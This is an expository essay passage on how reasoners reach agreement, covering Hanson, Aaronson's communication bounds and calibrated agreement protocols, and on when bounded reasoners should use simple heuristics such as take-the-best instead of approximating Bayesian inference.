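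Suppose that in some range of situations, Alice and Bob both recognise that her estimate is at least 20 points above his. Without errors, each one's average estimate over these situations would equal the true average, so their average errors must differ by at least 20 points. If Alice thinks her own average error is zero, she must think Bob's estimates are at least 20 points too low on average. Bob thinks his average error is zero, so they also disagree about how accurate his estimates are on average.

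Bob's average error is taken over all the possible situations, so it doesn't depend on which one is actual. Private evidence about the present case therefore can't explain this second disagreement. Hanson concludes that disagreements between such people are not fundamentally about information. If they share a prior, they must disagree about a calculation. In an example from Hanson's earlier thesis, *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, two people agree on a gold coin's dimensions and the price of gold but value the coin differently because they use different approximations of π.

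Hanson's argument doesn't show that the two reasoners will ever agree, since each may keep thinking the other is biased. A record of past estimates and outcomes could show who is right, but his model doesn't include one.

### How much talking and computing agreement takes

Aaronson proved that two ideal Bayesians need only about 1/(δε²) messages, up to a constant factor, for their credences to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. He had first conjectured that honest people can fail to agree because the conversation would take too long. For ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is on the order of 1,000 messages, however much each of them knows. The same holds if they send two-bit summaries instead of exact credences.

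This is surprising because pooling information can take far more communication. If Alice and Bob each hold n bits and want to estimate a randomly chosen function of all 2n bits to within 0.1, they generally have to exchange on the order of n bits. Agreement takes less communication because their credences only have to match each other.

A short conversation may still require a lot of computation, because an ideal Bayesian calculates a new posterior before every message. Aaronson's bounded reasoners instead estimate their credences by sampling states that fit their evidence. When an exact credence lies very close to the boundary between two messages, a tiny sampling error can change which message is sent. Aaronson therefore has both parties add random noise to their messages, which hides small errors. Even an observer with unlimited computing power who knew all their evidence could not reliably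 distinguish their conversation from one between ideal Bayesians who add the same noise.

The number of samples also doesn't depend on how much the parties know, but it grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶). For ε = δ = 0.1, the exponent is a billion, so the number of samples would have hundreds of millions of digits. The method also assumes that the parties can sample from their posteriors, which is intractable in general.

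### Calibrated conversations

In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) drop both Bayes' rule and the common prior. In their main example, a doctor and a predictive model with different evidence take turns forecasting an outcome for a new patient each day, such as whether a treatment will work. They stop when two successive forecasts are less than ε apart, and the outcome is then revealed.

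Each party must be *conversation calibrated*, which means its forecasts must be calibrated given the other party's last forecast. For example, on days when the doctor's last forecast was 40% and the model replied with 60% in a given round, the treatment must work 60% of the time. The same must hold for every other pair of forecasts in every round, and for the doctor's replies to the model. The parties may group each other's forecasts into narrow ranges, and the theorem allows small errors.

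A conversation-calibrated forecast has to be right on average given only itself and the other party's last forecast, whereas an ideal Bayesian's forecast has to be right on average given all her evidence and the whole conversation. Bayesians with a correct prior are automatically conversation-calibrated, however the other party makes its forecasts.

Collina and colleagues prove that, over a long enough series of days, two conversation-calibrated parties agree to within ε on at least a fraction 1 − δ of days, after at most about 1/(δε²) rounds. The proof tracks the squared error of their forecasts. In the example, the treatment works on 60% of the days in question, so changing the forecast from 40% to 60% lowers the average squared error from 0.28 to 0.24. This reduction of 0.04 is the square of the 0.2 gap between the forecasts.

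A conversation continues only if the gap is at least ε, so each reply that prolongs it lowers the squared error by at least ε² on average. If more than a fraction δ of conversations continue after a round, that round lowers the average squared error over all days by at least δε². This average is at most 1 at the start and can't fall below zero, so at most 1/(δε²) such rounds can occur.

For ε = δ = 0.1, the limit is 1,000 rounds, in line with Aaronson's result for ideal Bayesians. Real conversations could be much shorter. Exactly calibrated forecasts never have an average squared error above 0.25, so the same argument lowers the limit to about 250 rounds after the doctor's first reply. Long conversations make the forecasts more accurate, because each round that leaves more than 10% of cases unresolved lowers the average squared error by at least 0.001.

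The series of days has to be long because calibration takes time to establish. The algorithm that Collina and colleagues use requires on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) days, and the limit on rounds can then be twice as high. Ignoring constant factors, ε = δ = 0.1 requires about a billion days, or a billion patients if the doctor and the model discuss many each day. That is a lot of data, but the figure for Aaronson's bounded Bayesians had a billion in the exponent.

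Agreement can be faster if the parties recommend actions instead of stating probabilities. The doctor might name a treatment, and the model might reply with another. They stop when each forecasts that the other's choice is at most ε worse than its own, on a scale of benefit from 0 to 1. Each party's private forecasts must be right on average for each combination of its own recommendation and the other's last one. The limit is then about 1/(δε) rounds, or 100 in the example, because each disagreement raises the average benefit by at least ε instead of ε². The number of possible outcomes doesn't affect this limit.

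### Calibration against hostile data

These results require forecasts that are actually calibrated. A coherent Bayesian expects her forecasts to be calibrated, but if her prior is bad, they may not be. A forecaster can achieve calibration without any prior, even if an opponent chooses the data.

A forecaster who follows a deterministic rule can't be calibrated against an opponent who makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, as in Putnam's construction. But Foster and Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who randomizes her forecasts can bring them arbitrarily close to the observed frequencies, even if the opponent knows her method, as long as he decides the weather before learning the result of each random choice. Foster and Hart, in *Forecast Hedging and Calibration*, derive this and related results by choosing each forecast so that the expected track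 record can only improve.

Collina and colleagues use a simpler algorithm by Arunachaleswaran and co-authors, which doesn't need randomness. For 10,000 days, it uses forecasts in whole percentages:

1. Keep a record for each percentage of whether the days credited to it have had too much or too little rain.
2. Find two neighbouring percentages, such as 30% and 31%, where the lower one hasn't had too little rain and the higher one hasn't had too much. Such a pair always exists, because 0% can never have had too little rain and 100% can never have had too much.
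3. Forecast either of the two.
4. If it rains, credit the day to the higher percentage. If it stays dry, credit it to the lower one.

Whatever the weather, each day moves a record back towards balance or overshoots by at most one day of rain, so the 101 records can be off by at most 101 days in total. Crediting a day to the neighbouring percentage changes its forecast by at most one percentage point, which adds up to at most 100 days of rain over 10,000 days. So the forecaster could have been perfectly calibrated by changing her forecasts by a total of at most 201 days of rain, or about two percentage points a day on average.

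This doesn't contradict the argument about fixed rules, because it uses a more lenient measure of calibration, based on how much the forecasts would have to change to become calibrated. Suppose it always rains after a forecast of 49% and never after a forecast of 51%, and the two forecasts are equally common. Both are far from the observed frequencies, but changing each by one point, to 50%, would make the forecaster perfectly calibrated. The bound also holds after a stated number of days, whereas a logical inductor's calibration is guaranteed only in the limit.

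To take part in a conversation, a party can use any existing method for its first forecast. It then runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each later round and each range of the other party's last forecast. Each copy needs only simple arithmetic.

### What calibration gives up

Two ideal Bayesians with a correct common prior are guaranteed to agree in a single conversation with probability at least 1 − δ. Calibrated parties are guaranteed to agree only in most conversations over a long series. If they agree on 90% of patients, today's patient may be one of the other 10%. Even if they agree on a probability of 60% for this patient, that figure is right only on average over a group of patients, and this patient's evidence might justify a very different one.

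Calibrated forecasts may also give little information about individual cases. Foster and Hart (2023) describe weather that alternates between rainy and dry days. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has an average squared error of 0 and the second has 0.25. Two people who always say 50% would agree immediately.

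A forecaster can therefore have an excellent calibration record without knowing anything about the weather. In the conversation algorithm, a party's own observations of the patient affect only its first forecast. Its later replies depend on past outcomes and the other party's last forecast. This is enough for the parties to agree and improve their accuracy, but it may leave much of the evidence unused.

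### Pooling what the parties know

Even ideal Bayesians can agree without using all their evidence. In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) give an example in which Alice sees one fair random bit, Bob sees another, and both forecast whether the bits differ. Each says 50%, so they agree immediately, although they would know the answer if they shared their bits.

To do better than calibration alone allows, each party chooses a class of forecasting rules that use only its own evidence. On every set of days with the same pair of successive forecasts, its forecasts must be at least as accurate as those of the best rule in its class. The classes must also satisfy a *weak learning* condition: whenever a rule from a chosen joint class of rules that can use both parties' evidence beats a constant forecast, some rule in one party's class must also beat that constant forecast,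 even if only slightly.

Collina and colleagues prove that the average squared error of the final forecasts is then at most slightly above that of the best joint rule, and that the difference vanishes as the series grows. They argue that, given enough rounds, there must be one where neither party's rules can noticeably improve the forecasts. On days when the forecast is 60%, for example, no rule based on one party's evidence alone does better than always saying 60%. By the weak learning condition, no joint rule does better either. The same holds for every other forecast, and later rounds don't make the predictions less accurate.

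The condition holds for linear rules, which forecast the outcome with a weighted sum of the available measurements. If a weighted sum of everyone's measurements helps to predict the outcome, then Alice's part of the sum or Bob's part must help on its own. The random bits don't violate the condition, because no linear rule does better than 50% on them, even with both bits. The theorem guarantees accuracy only relative to the chosen joint class, so the parties may still not find the answer.

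The parties may need to exchange forecasts to achieve this. Suppose Alice's instrument shows the true value plus a random error, and Bob knows only the error. Bob's evidence is useless alone, so his first forecast is always the same. Once he hears Alice's forecast, he can use the error to correct it. Collina and colleagues prove that in some cases no way of combining the parties' separate best forecasts can match the best linear rule on their pooled evidence. They also prove a new result for ideal Bayesians with any correct common prior. Once they agree, they are at least about as accurate as the best linear rule.

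Averaging calibrated forecasts can produce a forecast that is less well calibrated. Suppose rain has a prior probability of 50%, and two forecasters with independent evidence each say 80%. Each forecaster's evidence favours rain by four to one, so the combined evidence favours it by sixteen to one, and the right forecast is 94% rather than the average of 80%. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) studies how to combine such reports when nobody knows how the forecasters' evidence is related. If records of past cases are available, the parties can instead look up how often the event happened after each pair of forecasts. *Refinement as a Service* (2026) considers two advertising platforms that combine their calibrated predictions of ad click rates into a more detailed calibrated prediction.

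Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, show how much two people can lose by agreeing too early when they see different evidence and want to choose a good joint action. In some problems, the two agree on an action immediately but get a payoff of at most 2^(−c/2), where c is the number of bits that the best conversation would take. If c is 20, they get at most about 0.001 out of a possible 1.

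If people keep talking until they reach an agreement that further discussion would never change, they are guaranteed a payoff of at least 2^(−c/2), but this can take a number of rounds proportional to the number of possible observations. With a million possible observations, reaching such an agreement might take on the order of a million rounds, while each person could report her own observation in 20 bits.

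Bedaywi and colleagues therefore design conversations to achieve a high payoff rather than agreement. Their algorithm sorts each person's possible observations into a limited number of groups, chosen so that a short conversation about the groups is nearly as useful as one about the observations themselves. It runs in polynomial time. If a conversation of c bits can achieve some payoff, the algorithm finds one that comes close to that payoff, with a length that grows exponentially with c but doesn't depend on the number of possible observations. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm that has to find perfect decisions can avoid exponential growth in general.

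A short, useful conversation exists whenever the weak learning condition holds, so this method needs a weaker assumption about how the parties' evidence combines. But it requires the joint probabilities of everything the parties might observe, and its running time grows with the number of possible observations. Calibrated parties don't need these probabilities, though they need a long record of outcomes.

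## When should a bounded reasoner use simple rules instead of approximating Bayes?

People make many everyday judgements without the long records of forecasts and outcomes that even a calibrated conversation requires. Someone asked which of two cities is larger, for example, may remember only that one is a capital and choose that one. In *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, Thorstad gives three reasons why ignoring evidence in this way can be rational. Using more evidence may take more effort than the extra accuracy is worth, and the fuller calculation may be beyond the person's abilities. And even with unlimited computation, a rule that ignores information would sometimes predict better than one that uses it all.

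### Take-the-best and tallying

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein described the best-known simple rule, *take-the-best*, in 1996. To judge which of two cities is larger, a person proceeds as follows:

1. Rank the available cues, such as being a capital or having an airport, by how reliable they are.
2. Check the most reliable cue.
3. If it favours one city, judge that city to be larger and stop.
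4. Otherwise move to the next cue, and guess if none remain.

A cue's *validity* measures how reliable it is. Validity is the proportion of pairs in which the city the cue favours is larger, counting only pairs in which the cue favours one city. If a country has ten cities and its capital is larger than eight of the other nine, being the capital has a validity of 8/9, or 89%.

*Tallying* ignores the ranking and picks the city that more cues favour. If one city has only the most valid cue and the other has only the next three, take-the-best picks the first and tallying picks the second.

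Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage identified when take-the-best loses nothing by stopping early. Suppose the right way to compare cities is to give each yes-or-no cue a weight and add up the weights of the cues each city has. If every weight is larger than the sum of the weights below it, as in 8, 4, 2 and 1, take-the-best always agrees with the weighted sum, provided it ranks the cues in order of weight. A city that wins on the first cue leads by 8, and the other cues can reduce that lead by at most 7. With weights of 5, 4, 3 and 2, the lower cues total 9 and can outweigh the first cue's 5, so the two methods sometimes disagree.

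Take-the-best gives a judgement without a credence. Using the validity of the deciding cue as a credence can make a person overconfident. Suppose a cue favours one city in 100 pairs and is right in 80 of them, so its validity is 80%. In 40 of these pairs, a better cue decides first. If the lower cue would have been right in 38 of those 40, it is right in only 42 of the 60 pairs it decides, or 70%.

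### Why ignoring information can improve predictions

Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan argued in 1974 that adding up cues with equal weights often predicts about as well as linear regression, which uses the weights that best fit past cases. Regression can also assign equal weights, so it always fits past cases at least as well, but it can predict new cases less accurately.

Suppose a school predicts exam marks from eight unrelated yes-or-no cues, each scored as +1 or −1. A pupil's mark is a weighted sum of the cues plus unpredictable variation with variance 100. If the school uses regression to estimate the eight weights from 20 past pupils, its average squared error on those pupils is 100 × (1 − 8/20) = 60. On new pupils with the same combinations of cues, it is 100 × (1 + 8/20) = 140. The error is higher on new pupils because the estimated weights partly fit chance variation in the first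 20 marks, which doesn't recur.

Suppose the school instead fixes one common weight for all the cues in advance. If the squared difference between the true weights and this common weight averages 2.5, this adds 8 × 2.5 = 20 to the unavoidable error of 100. The total is 120 for both past and new pupils, so equal weights do worse than regression on past pupils but better on new ones.

The rule's extra error of 20 is what statisticians call squared *bias*. It comes from the form of the rule and doesn't shrink with more data. Regression's extra error of 40 on new pupils is *variance*, which arises because a different sample of pupils would have given different weights, and which falls as the sample grows. With 40 past pupils, the two methods would predict equally well for new pupils, and with more than 40, regression would do better.

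Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love showed in 2018 that both tallying and take-the-best can be recovered as Bayesian inference with an extreme prior. To see this for equal weights, suppose that in the exam example a Bayesian's prior for each weight is a bell curve centred on the common value. If the prior's variance is zero, she uses equal weights whatever the data, and if it is unlimited, she uses the regression estimates. Now suppose the variance is 2.5, which matches how much the weights really differ. With 20 past pupils, she moves each weight a third of the way from the common value to the regression estimate, and with 80 pupils two thirds of the way.

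| Average squared error | 20 past pupils | New pupils, after 20 | 80 past pupils | New pupils, after 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 60 | 140 | 90 | 110 |
| Equal weights | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Bayesian, prior variance 2.5 | 87 | 113 | 93 | 107 |

The Bayesian does best on new pupils in both cases. The simple rule beats a method that behaves as if nothing were known about the weights beforehand, not Bayesian inference itself. When data are scarce, equal weights give much of the benefit of a good prior without anyone stating one. But they depend on the assumption that the weights are similar, just as a Bayesian depends on her prior.

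### Coming as close as possible to the ideal

Simple rules are not designed to resemble Bayesian inference, so whether a bounded reasoner should use them depends partly on what she should aim for. One answer is that she should come as close to the Bayesian ideal as her limits allow. Zynda's comparison of coherence to the specification for a cylinder suggests this view, and the philosopher Julia Staffel has developed it in detail. A theorem by De Bona and Staffel supports it by showing that moving straight towards the nearest coherent credences makes a reasoner more accurate whatever the truth is.

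David Thorstad argues in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* that bounded reasoners nevertheless often have to give up some coherence to become more accurate. His example starts from a weakness of take-the-best. A city that wins on the first cue is judged larger however badly it does on the others. A natural repair is to keep reading cues until one city leads by two. Suppose three cities have the following scores, with the most valid cue first and higher scores indicating a larger city:

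| Cue | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The repaired rule picks A over B after using all five cues, B over C after four, and C over A after two. These three judgements can't all be true, so anyone with a credence above two thirds in each is open to a Dutch book. Take-the-best never produces such a cycle, and here it ranks the cities in the order C, B, A.

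The consistent order may be less accurate. If the cities' true order is A, B, C, take-the-best gets all three comparisons wrong, while the repaired rule gets two right. Reading every cue for every pair would give the correct order here, but it takes 15 checks, versus 11 for the repaired rule and 4 for take-the-best. Thorstad points out that considering everything is often infeasible.

Using several procedures can also cause inconsistency. In another of Thorstad's examples, a shopper compares two cereals carefully, buys the better one, and then keeps buying it out of habit while its maker gradually shrinks the box and raises the price. When she next compares the cereals carefully, she switches, which is inconsistent with her choice the week before because nothing has changed since then. A shopper who applied one crude rule every week, such as buying the higher-quality cereal, would stay consistent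 but would keep buying what has become the worse product.

This is consistent with De Bona and Staffel's theorem, which compares sets of credences, not the procedures that produce them. After using the repaired rule, a reasoner could still improve her credences by moving to the nearest coherent ones, if finding them took no effort. But a procedure that guarantees coherent answers may start with less accurate credences, or take more work than she can do.

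It is less clear how often the trade-off arises. Thorstad doesn't measure the repaired rule's accuracy. He expects it to do better than take-the-best because, as the required lead grows, the rule turns into tallying, which is known to predict well in many settings. In the three-city example, one or two of a cycle's three comparisons are always right. If the true order were C, B, A, take-the-best would get all three right and the repaired rule would get only one.

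If Thorstad is right, defenders of coherence have to decide how much it should count. They could say that coherence is one kind of rational requirement, and accept that it often isn't what a person should pursue overall. They could insist on coherence even when it makes judgements less accurate, but would then have to explain why anyone should prefer consistent judgements to more accurate ones. Or they could balance coherence against accuracy, which requires some way of weighing the two.

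### The theory of the second best

The advice to approximate an ideal is also ambiguous, because it could mean copying the ideal's features or preserving the relationships between them. *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be* (Daoust, 2024) gives the example of an ideal party with 100 guests and 100 pieces of cake. If no guests come, making 100 pieces of cake would copy a feature of the ideal party but be pointless. Preserving the ratio of one piece per guest seems more sensible. However, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that preserving the ideal's relationships can also be a mistake, a result known as the *theory of the second best*.

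In Daoust's main example, a person gets a benefit of ab + bc + ca from a apples, b bananas and c cherries, and can have only amounts that satisfy

a + b²c² + (b² + c²)/4 = 1

Her best choice is about 0.577 apples, 0.668 bananas and 0.668 cherries, which gives a benefit of 1.218. At this point, one condition sets the balance between apples and cherries, and another sets the balance between bananas and cherries, which here means equal amounts of the two.

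Suppose something prevents her from meeting the ideal's condition for apples and cherries, and leaves her with too few apples. In Daoust's version, the benefit of a little more apple, relative to that of a little more cherry, is always twice what the ideal balance requires. If she still meets the other condition, equal amounts of bananas and cherries, the best she can do is about 0.30 apples and 0.79 of each of the others, for a benefit of 1.097. She does better if she breaks that condition too, since 0.328 apples, 0.626 bananas and 0.946 cherries give her a benefit of 1.108.

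Daoust constructs a similar case for credences. Anna knows that A and B are independent and that there is a 50% chance that both are true. Her penalty is the squared error in her implied credence that both are true, plus the squared difference between 1 and the sum of her credences in B and not-B. She can hold only certain combinations of credences. One has a penalty of zero, but Daoust then adds a restriction that rules it out. The lowest penalty still available to Anna is 0.0198, with credences in B and not-B that sum to about 0.94. If she insisted that they sum to 1, her penalty would rise to about 0.0245.

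The example shows the danger of trying to satisfy as many of the ideal's rules as possible, one at a time. It is consistent with Staffel's advice to minimise the distance from the ideal, because Anna's penalty is a measure of distance and her best credences minimise it. Staffel makes a similar point when she writes that thinkers who can't comply with one principle of rationality may have to violate others to be as rational as they can.

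The problem arises only when the parts of the ideal affect one another. If a reasoner's penalty is the sum of her squared errors on unrelated statements, and one of her credences is stuck at the wrong value, she should still correct the others. Daoust also concedes that the theory restricts which values credences can take, while research on bounded rationality usually restricts which mental operations a person can perform. His model may therefore not apply to someone who just has too little time.

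### Counting the cost of computation

Another answer is that a bounded reasoner should use whichever available procedure gives the best results after a deduction for the computation it uses. In this view, approximating Bayes' rule has no value in itself. Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, called a system that meets this standard *boundedly optimal*.

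Horvitz's example is a computer that advises on an intensive care patient who is having trouble breathing. Spending more time calculating the probability of a condition makes the computer's answer more precise, but the delay makes it less useful to the patient. Horvitz drew this trade-off as curves, but invented numbers can illustrate it instead.

Suppose that simulating a full model of the patient gives an answer worth 60 units after two minutes, 80 after four and 95 after eight, before allowing for the delay. A simplified model that leaves out the weaker connections gives one worth 60 after one minute, 70 after two and 74 after four. A standard treatment is worth 50 and is available at once. Each minute of delay reduces the value of an answer by 5% in a routine case and by 30% in an emergency. The best results are then:

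| Procedure | Routine case | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Full simulation | 65, after 4 minutes | 29, after 2 minutes |
| Simplified model | 63, after 2 minutes | 42, after 1 minute |
| Standard treatment | 50, at once | 50, at once |

Although the most careful procedure is the best one for routine cases, it is the worst one in an emergency. Horvitz wrote that limited resources can "convert the strictest formalists into admirers of heuristics".

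Icard scored a program by its expected payoff minus an expected penalty for computation, and applied this measure to a task where an agent predicts a hidden feature of a new object. The ideal method considers every way of grouping the objects seen so far, and ten objects can be grouped in 115,975 ways. Icard compared particle filters, which keep a few possible groupings, with a crude agent that used only counts from objects it had seen before and guessed when an object was new.

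When the agents had seen eight objects with five features each, a ten-particle filter was right 64.0% of the time and the crude agent 55.5%. With 30 objects of three features each, the filter was right 66.2% of the time and the crude agent 65.4%. The crude agent also beat filters with one, two or five particles in this second setting, and it is the better choice there if running the ten-particle filter uses up more than 0.8% of the payoff for a right answer. Icard concludes that the best program for a bounded agent sometimes looks nothing like the ideal or an approximation to it.

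Davis also reports Icard's result, from *Bayes, Bounds, and Rational Analysis* (2018), that rules with no Bayesian basis can sometimes do better than approximate Bayesian inference with the same resources. Davis argues that the search for a good procedure should also cover how the reasoner represents the problem, since a calculation that is slow with one representation may be fast with another. Many psychologists call this general approach *resource rationality*. Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths set it out in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020) and use it to reconcile the mind's most impressive abilities with people's apparent irrationality.

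### Choosing how to choose

This standard seems to lead to a regress. Finding the best procedure itself uses some of the reasoner's limited computation, so the reasoner might need a second procedure to decide how long to search for the first, a third to choose the second, and so on.

Horvitz replied that experience or a rule of thumb would have to limit the effort spent on choosing a procedure. In the emergency, spending one minute comparing the three procedures would reduce the value of the standard treatment from 50 to 35, so a fixed instruction to use that treatment at once would be better, even if the computer never worked out why.

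A standard for judging procedures also needn't be a procedure that anyone follows. In 1995, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian applied bounded optimality to whole programs. A program is boundedly optimal if no other program that can run on the same machine does better on average in the intended environment. Any computation the program uses to choose its methods counts toward its total computation, so the definition avoids the regress of assessing further levels. Finding the best program may still be extremely hard for its designer.

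Thorstad notes that people can also learn from experience which procedure to use. Suppose a person loses 50 units through poor decisions while trying out two rules, and the better rule then gains her one unit more per decision than the rule she would otherwise have used. She recovers this loss after 50 further decisions. If the average rewards of a few procedures are stable, choosing among them is an ordinary bandit problem, and the usual regret bound for exact Thompson sampling applies. This guarantee doesn't cover procedures she never considers or decisions she faces only once.

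### Fitting the rule to the environment

Gigerenzer argues instead that a person should have a collection of simple rules and use each where it works. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon compared human rationality to a pair of scissors whose blades are the limits of the mind and the structure of the environment. A rule is *ecologically rational* if it fits the environment in which the person uses it.

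In the exam example, equal weights did well because the true weights were similar and data were scarce. Suppose there were instead four cues with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. The best common weight would then be 3.75, which would add 28.75 to the average squared error, and regression would predict new pupils' results better once it had data on 14 past pupils. Tallying would also misjudge many comparisons between pupils, whereas take-the-best would be right as often as the correct weighted sum. Take-the-best would fit the problem poorly if the true weights were equal.

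Thorstad argues that a rule's performance across an environment is also a fairer test than a single result, which may be due to luck. Every well-known simple rule does badly in some situations, so an experiment in which people make mistakes doesn't by itself show that their rule is irrational. Critics have to show that the rule fails often in the situations where people normally use it.

Gigerenzer's view resembles bounded optimality, which also judges a program by its results in a given environment. But his view gives limits on computation a smaller role, since a simple rule can be more accurate than a complex one even when computation is unlimited. It also doesn't require anyone to calculate or use the best possible rule.

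The guarantees of ecological rationality are only as reliable as the description of the environment. A cue's validity of 89%, for example, is an average over one set of cities. Someone choosing the pairs could pick only those in which the most valid cue points to the wrong city, and take-the-best would be wrong every time. A regression or Bayesian model can also fail on such pairs, but a reasoner who keeps reading the other cues may notice that they disagree. People also have to recognise which environment they are in, and they can't learn this from the rule itself.

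### Does approximating Bayes make a mind Bayesian?

Many cognitive scientists describe people as approximately Bayesian. Levy (2023) argues in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?* that such models could fit human behaviour perfectly without showing that people meet the Bayesian standard.

His main example is a theory of how people judge whether a tower of bricks will fall. According to the theory, people run rough mental simulations of the physics, allowing for uncertainty about where the bricks are. The researchers estimated that people run only about three to seven simulations. With five, an event with a 10% chance would appear in none of them 59% of the time.

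In a 2020 experiment with scenes of this kind, people sometimes committed the conjunction fallacy, giving "A and B" a higher probability than A. Supporters of the theory later proposed that this happens because people simulate only some of the objects. Levy doesn't dispute this explanation, but he objects that the answer is still fallacious, so a process that approximates Bayes can fall well short of the Bayesian standard.

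Levy also asks what "approximate" means. A physicist who can't solve the equations for several orbiting planets may simulate them instead. She deliberately looks for a solution that takes less computation, and she knows that more computation will bring it as close to the right one as she likes. People who imagine a tower falling usually aren't trying to save computation on a Bayesian problem, and a handful of simulations doesn't come close to the right answer. Scientists may borrow an algorithm that statisticians call an approximation and keep the name when the conditions that justified it no longer hold. *Approximating Bayes?* (Levy, 2025) later considers three interpretations of the claim that the mind approximates Bayesian inference and finds problems with each.

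This objection is strongest against claims about credences. A guarantee that sampling converges in the limit provides little assurance about five samples. But Vul and colleagues found that one or a few samples can be enough to choose well between two actions, so a mind whose credences approximate Bayes poorly can still make fairly good decisions.

Levy accepts that people may make the best use of limited resources, but thinks this changes the question. Resource rationality concerns how well thinking serves a person's goals, whereas the Bayesian standard concerns what the evidence supports. A doctor may be right to stop after one minute and give the standard treatment, but this doesn't make it correct for her to have 100% credence in her diagnosis. Levy would keep the ideal standard, especially for science, even if a more forgiving one is appropriate in everyday life.

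### Keeping the ideal as a standard of evaluation

Jennifer Carr defends a similar position in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, arguing that requirements people can't meet may still apply to them. Her analogy is a library borrower who ought to return her books by six o'clock. If it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. This second instruction applies only because she will be late, and she still breaks the first rule by being late. Similarly, a person ideally ought never to forget evidence, but if she has forgotten some, she ought to have credences that fit what she remembers.

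Carr thinks only the ideal standard is independent of convention and context. To say what a limited person ought to believe, we have to decide which limits to take for granted, and Carr sees no principled way to decide. For example, we usually excuse a small memory but not wishful thinking, although both are common and people can partly overcome both.

Carr also doubts that the second-best beliefs are always the closest to the ideal. Suppose someone jumps straight from the axioms of arithmetic to the theorem that every whole number is the sum of four squares. An ideal reasoner would see at once that the theorem follows, but we would normally call this person's belief a lucky guess. Carr suggests that communities accept only a limited set of inferences because people need to trust one another's conclusions. The accepted rules can therefore forbid a step that would bring someone closer to the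 ideal. Staffel's measures of distance would rank such cases differently, but Carr suggests reading them as a proposal for better standards, not a description of the ones people use.

Thorstad replies that there is a principled line. We should take for granted the fixed structure of a person's mind, such as her working memory capacity, but not what she does with it, because she can choose a more reliable rule but not a larger memory. He admits that the line isn't perfectly sharp, and compares it to the distinction between blameworthy and blameless ignorance. If he is right, judgements about bounded reasoners needn't depend on convention, though they still require facts about the particular mind and its environment.

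A reasoner can judge a simple rule against the Bayesian ideal and still choose to use the rule. In the exam example with 20 past pupils, the average squared error is 113 for the exact Bayesian forecast and 120 for equal weights. A school that knows this can decide whether the gain in accuracy is worth the extra effort. For larger problems, the comparison may be possible only in simulations or on small cases, because the simple rule is meant to avoid computing the ideal answer.
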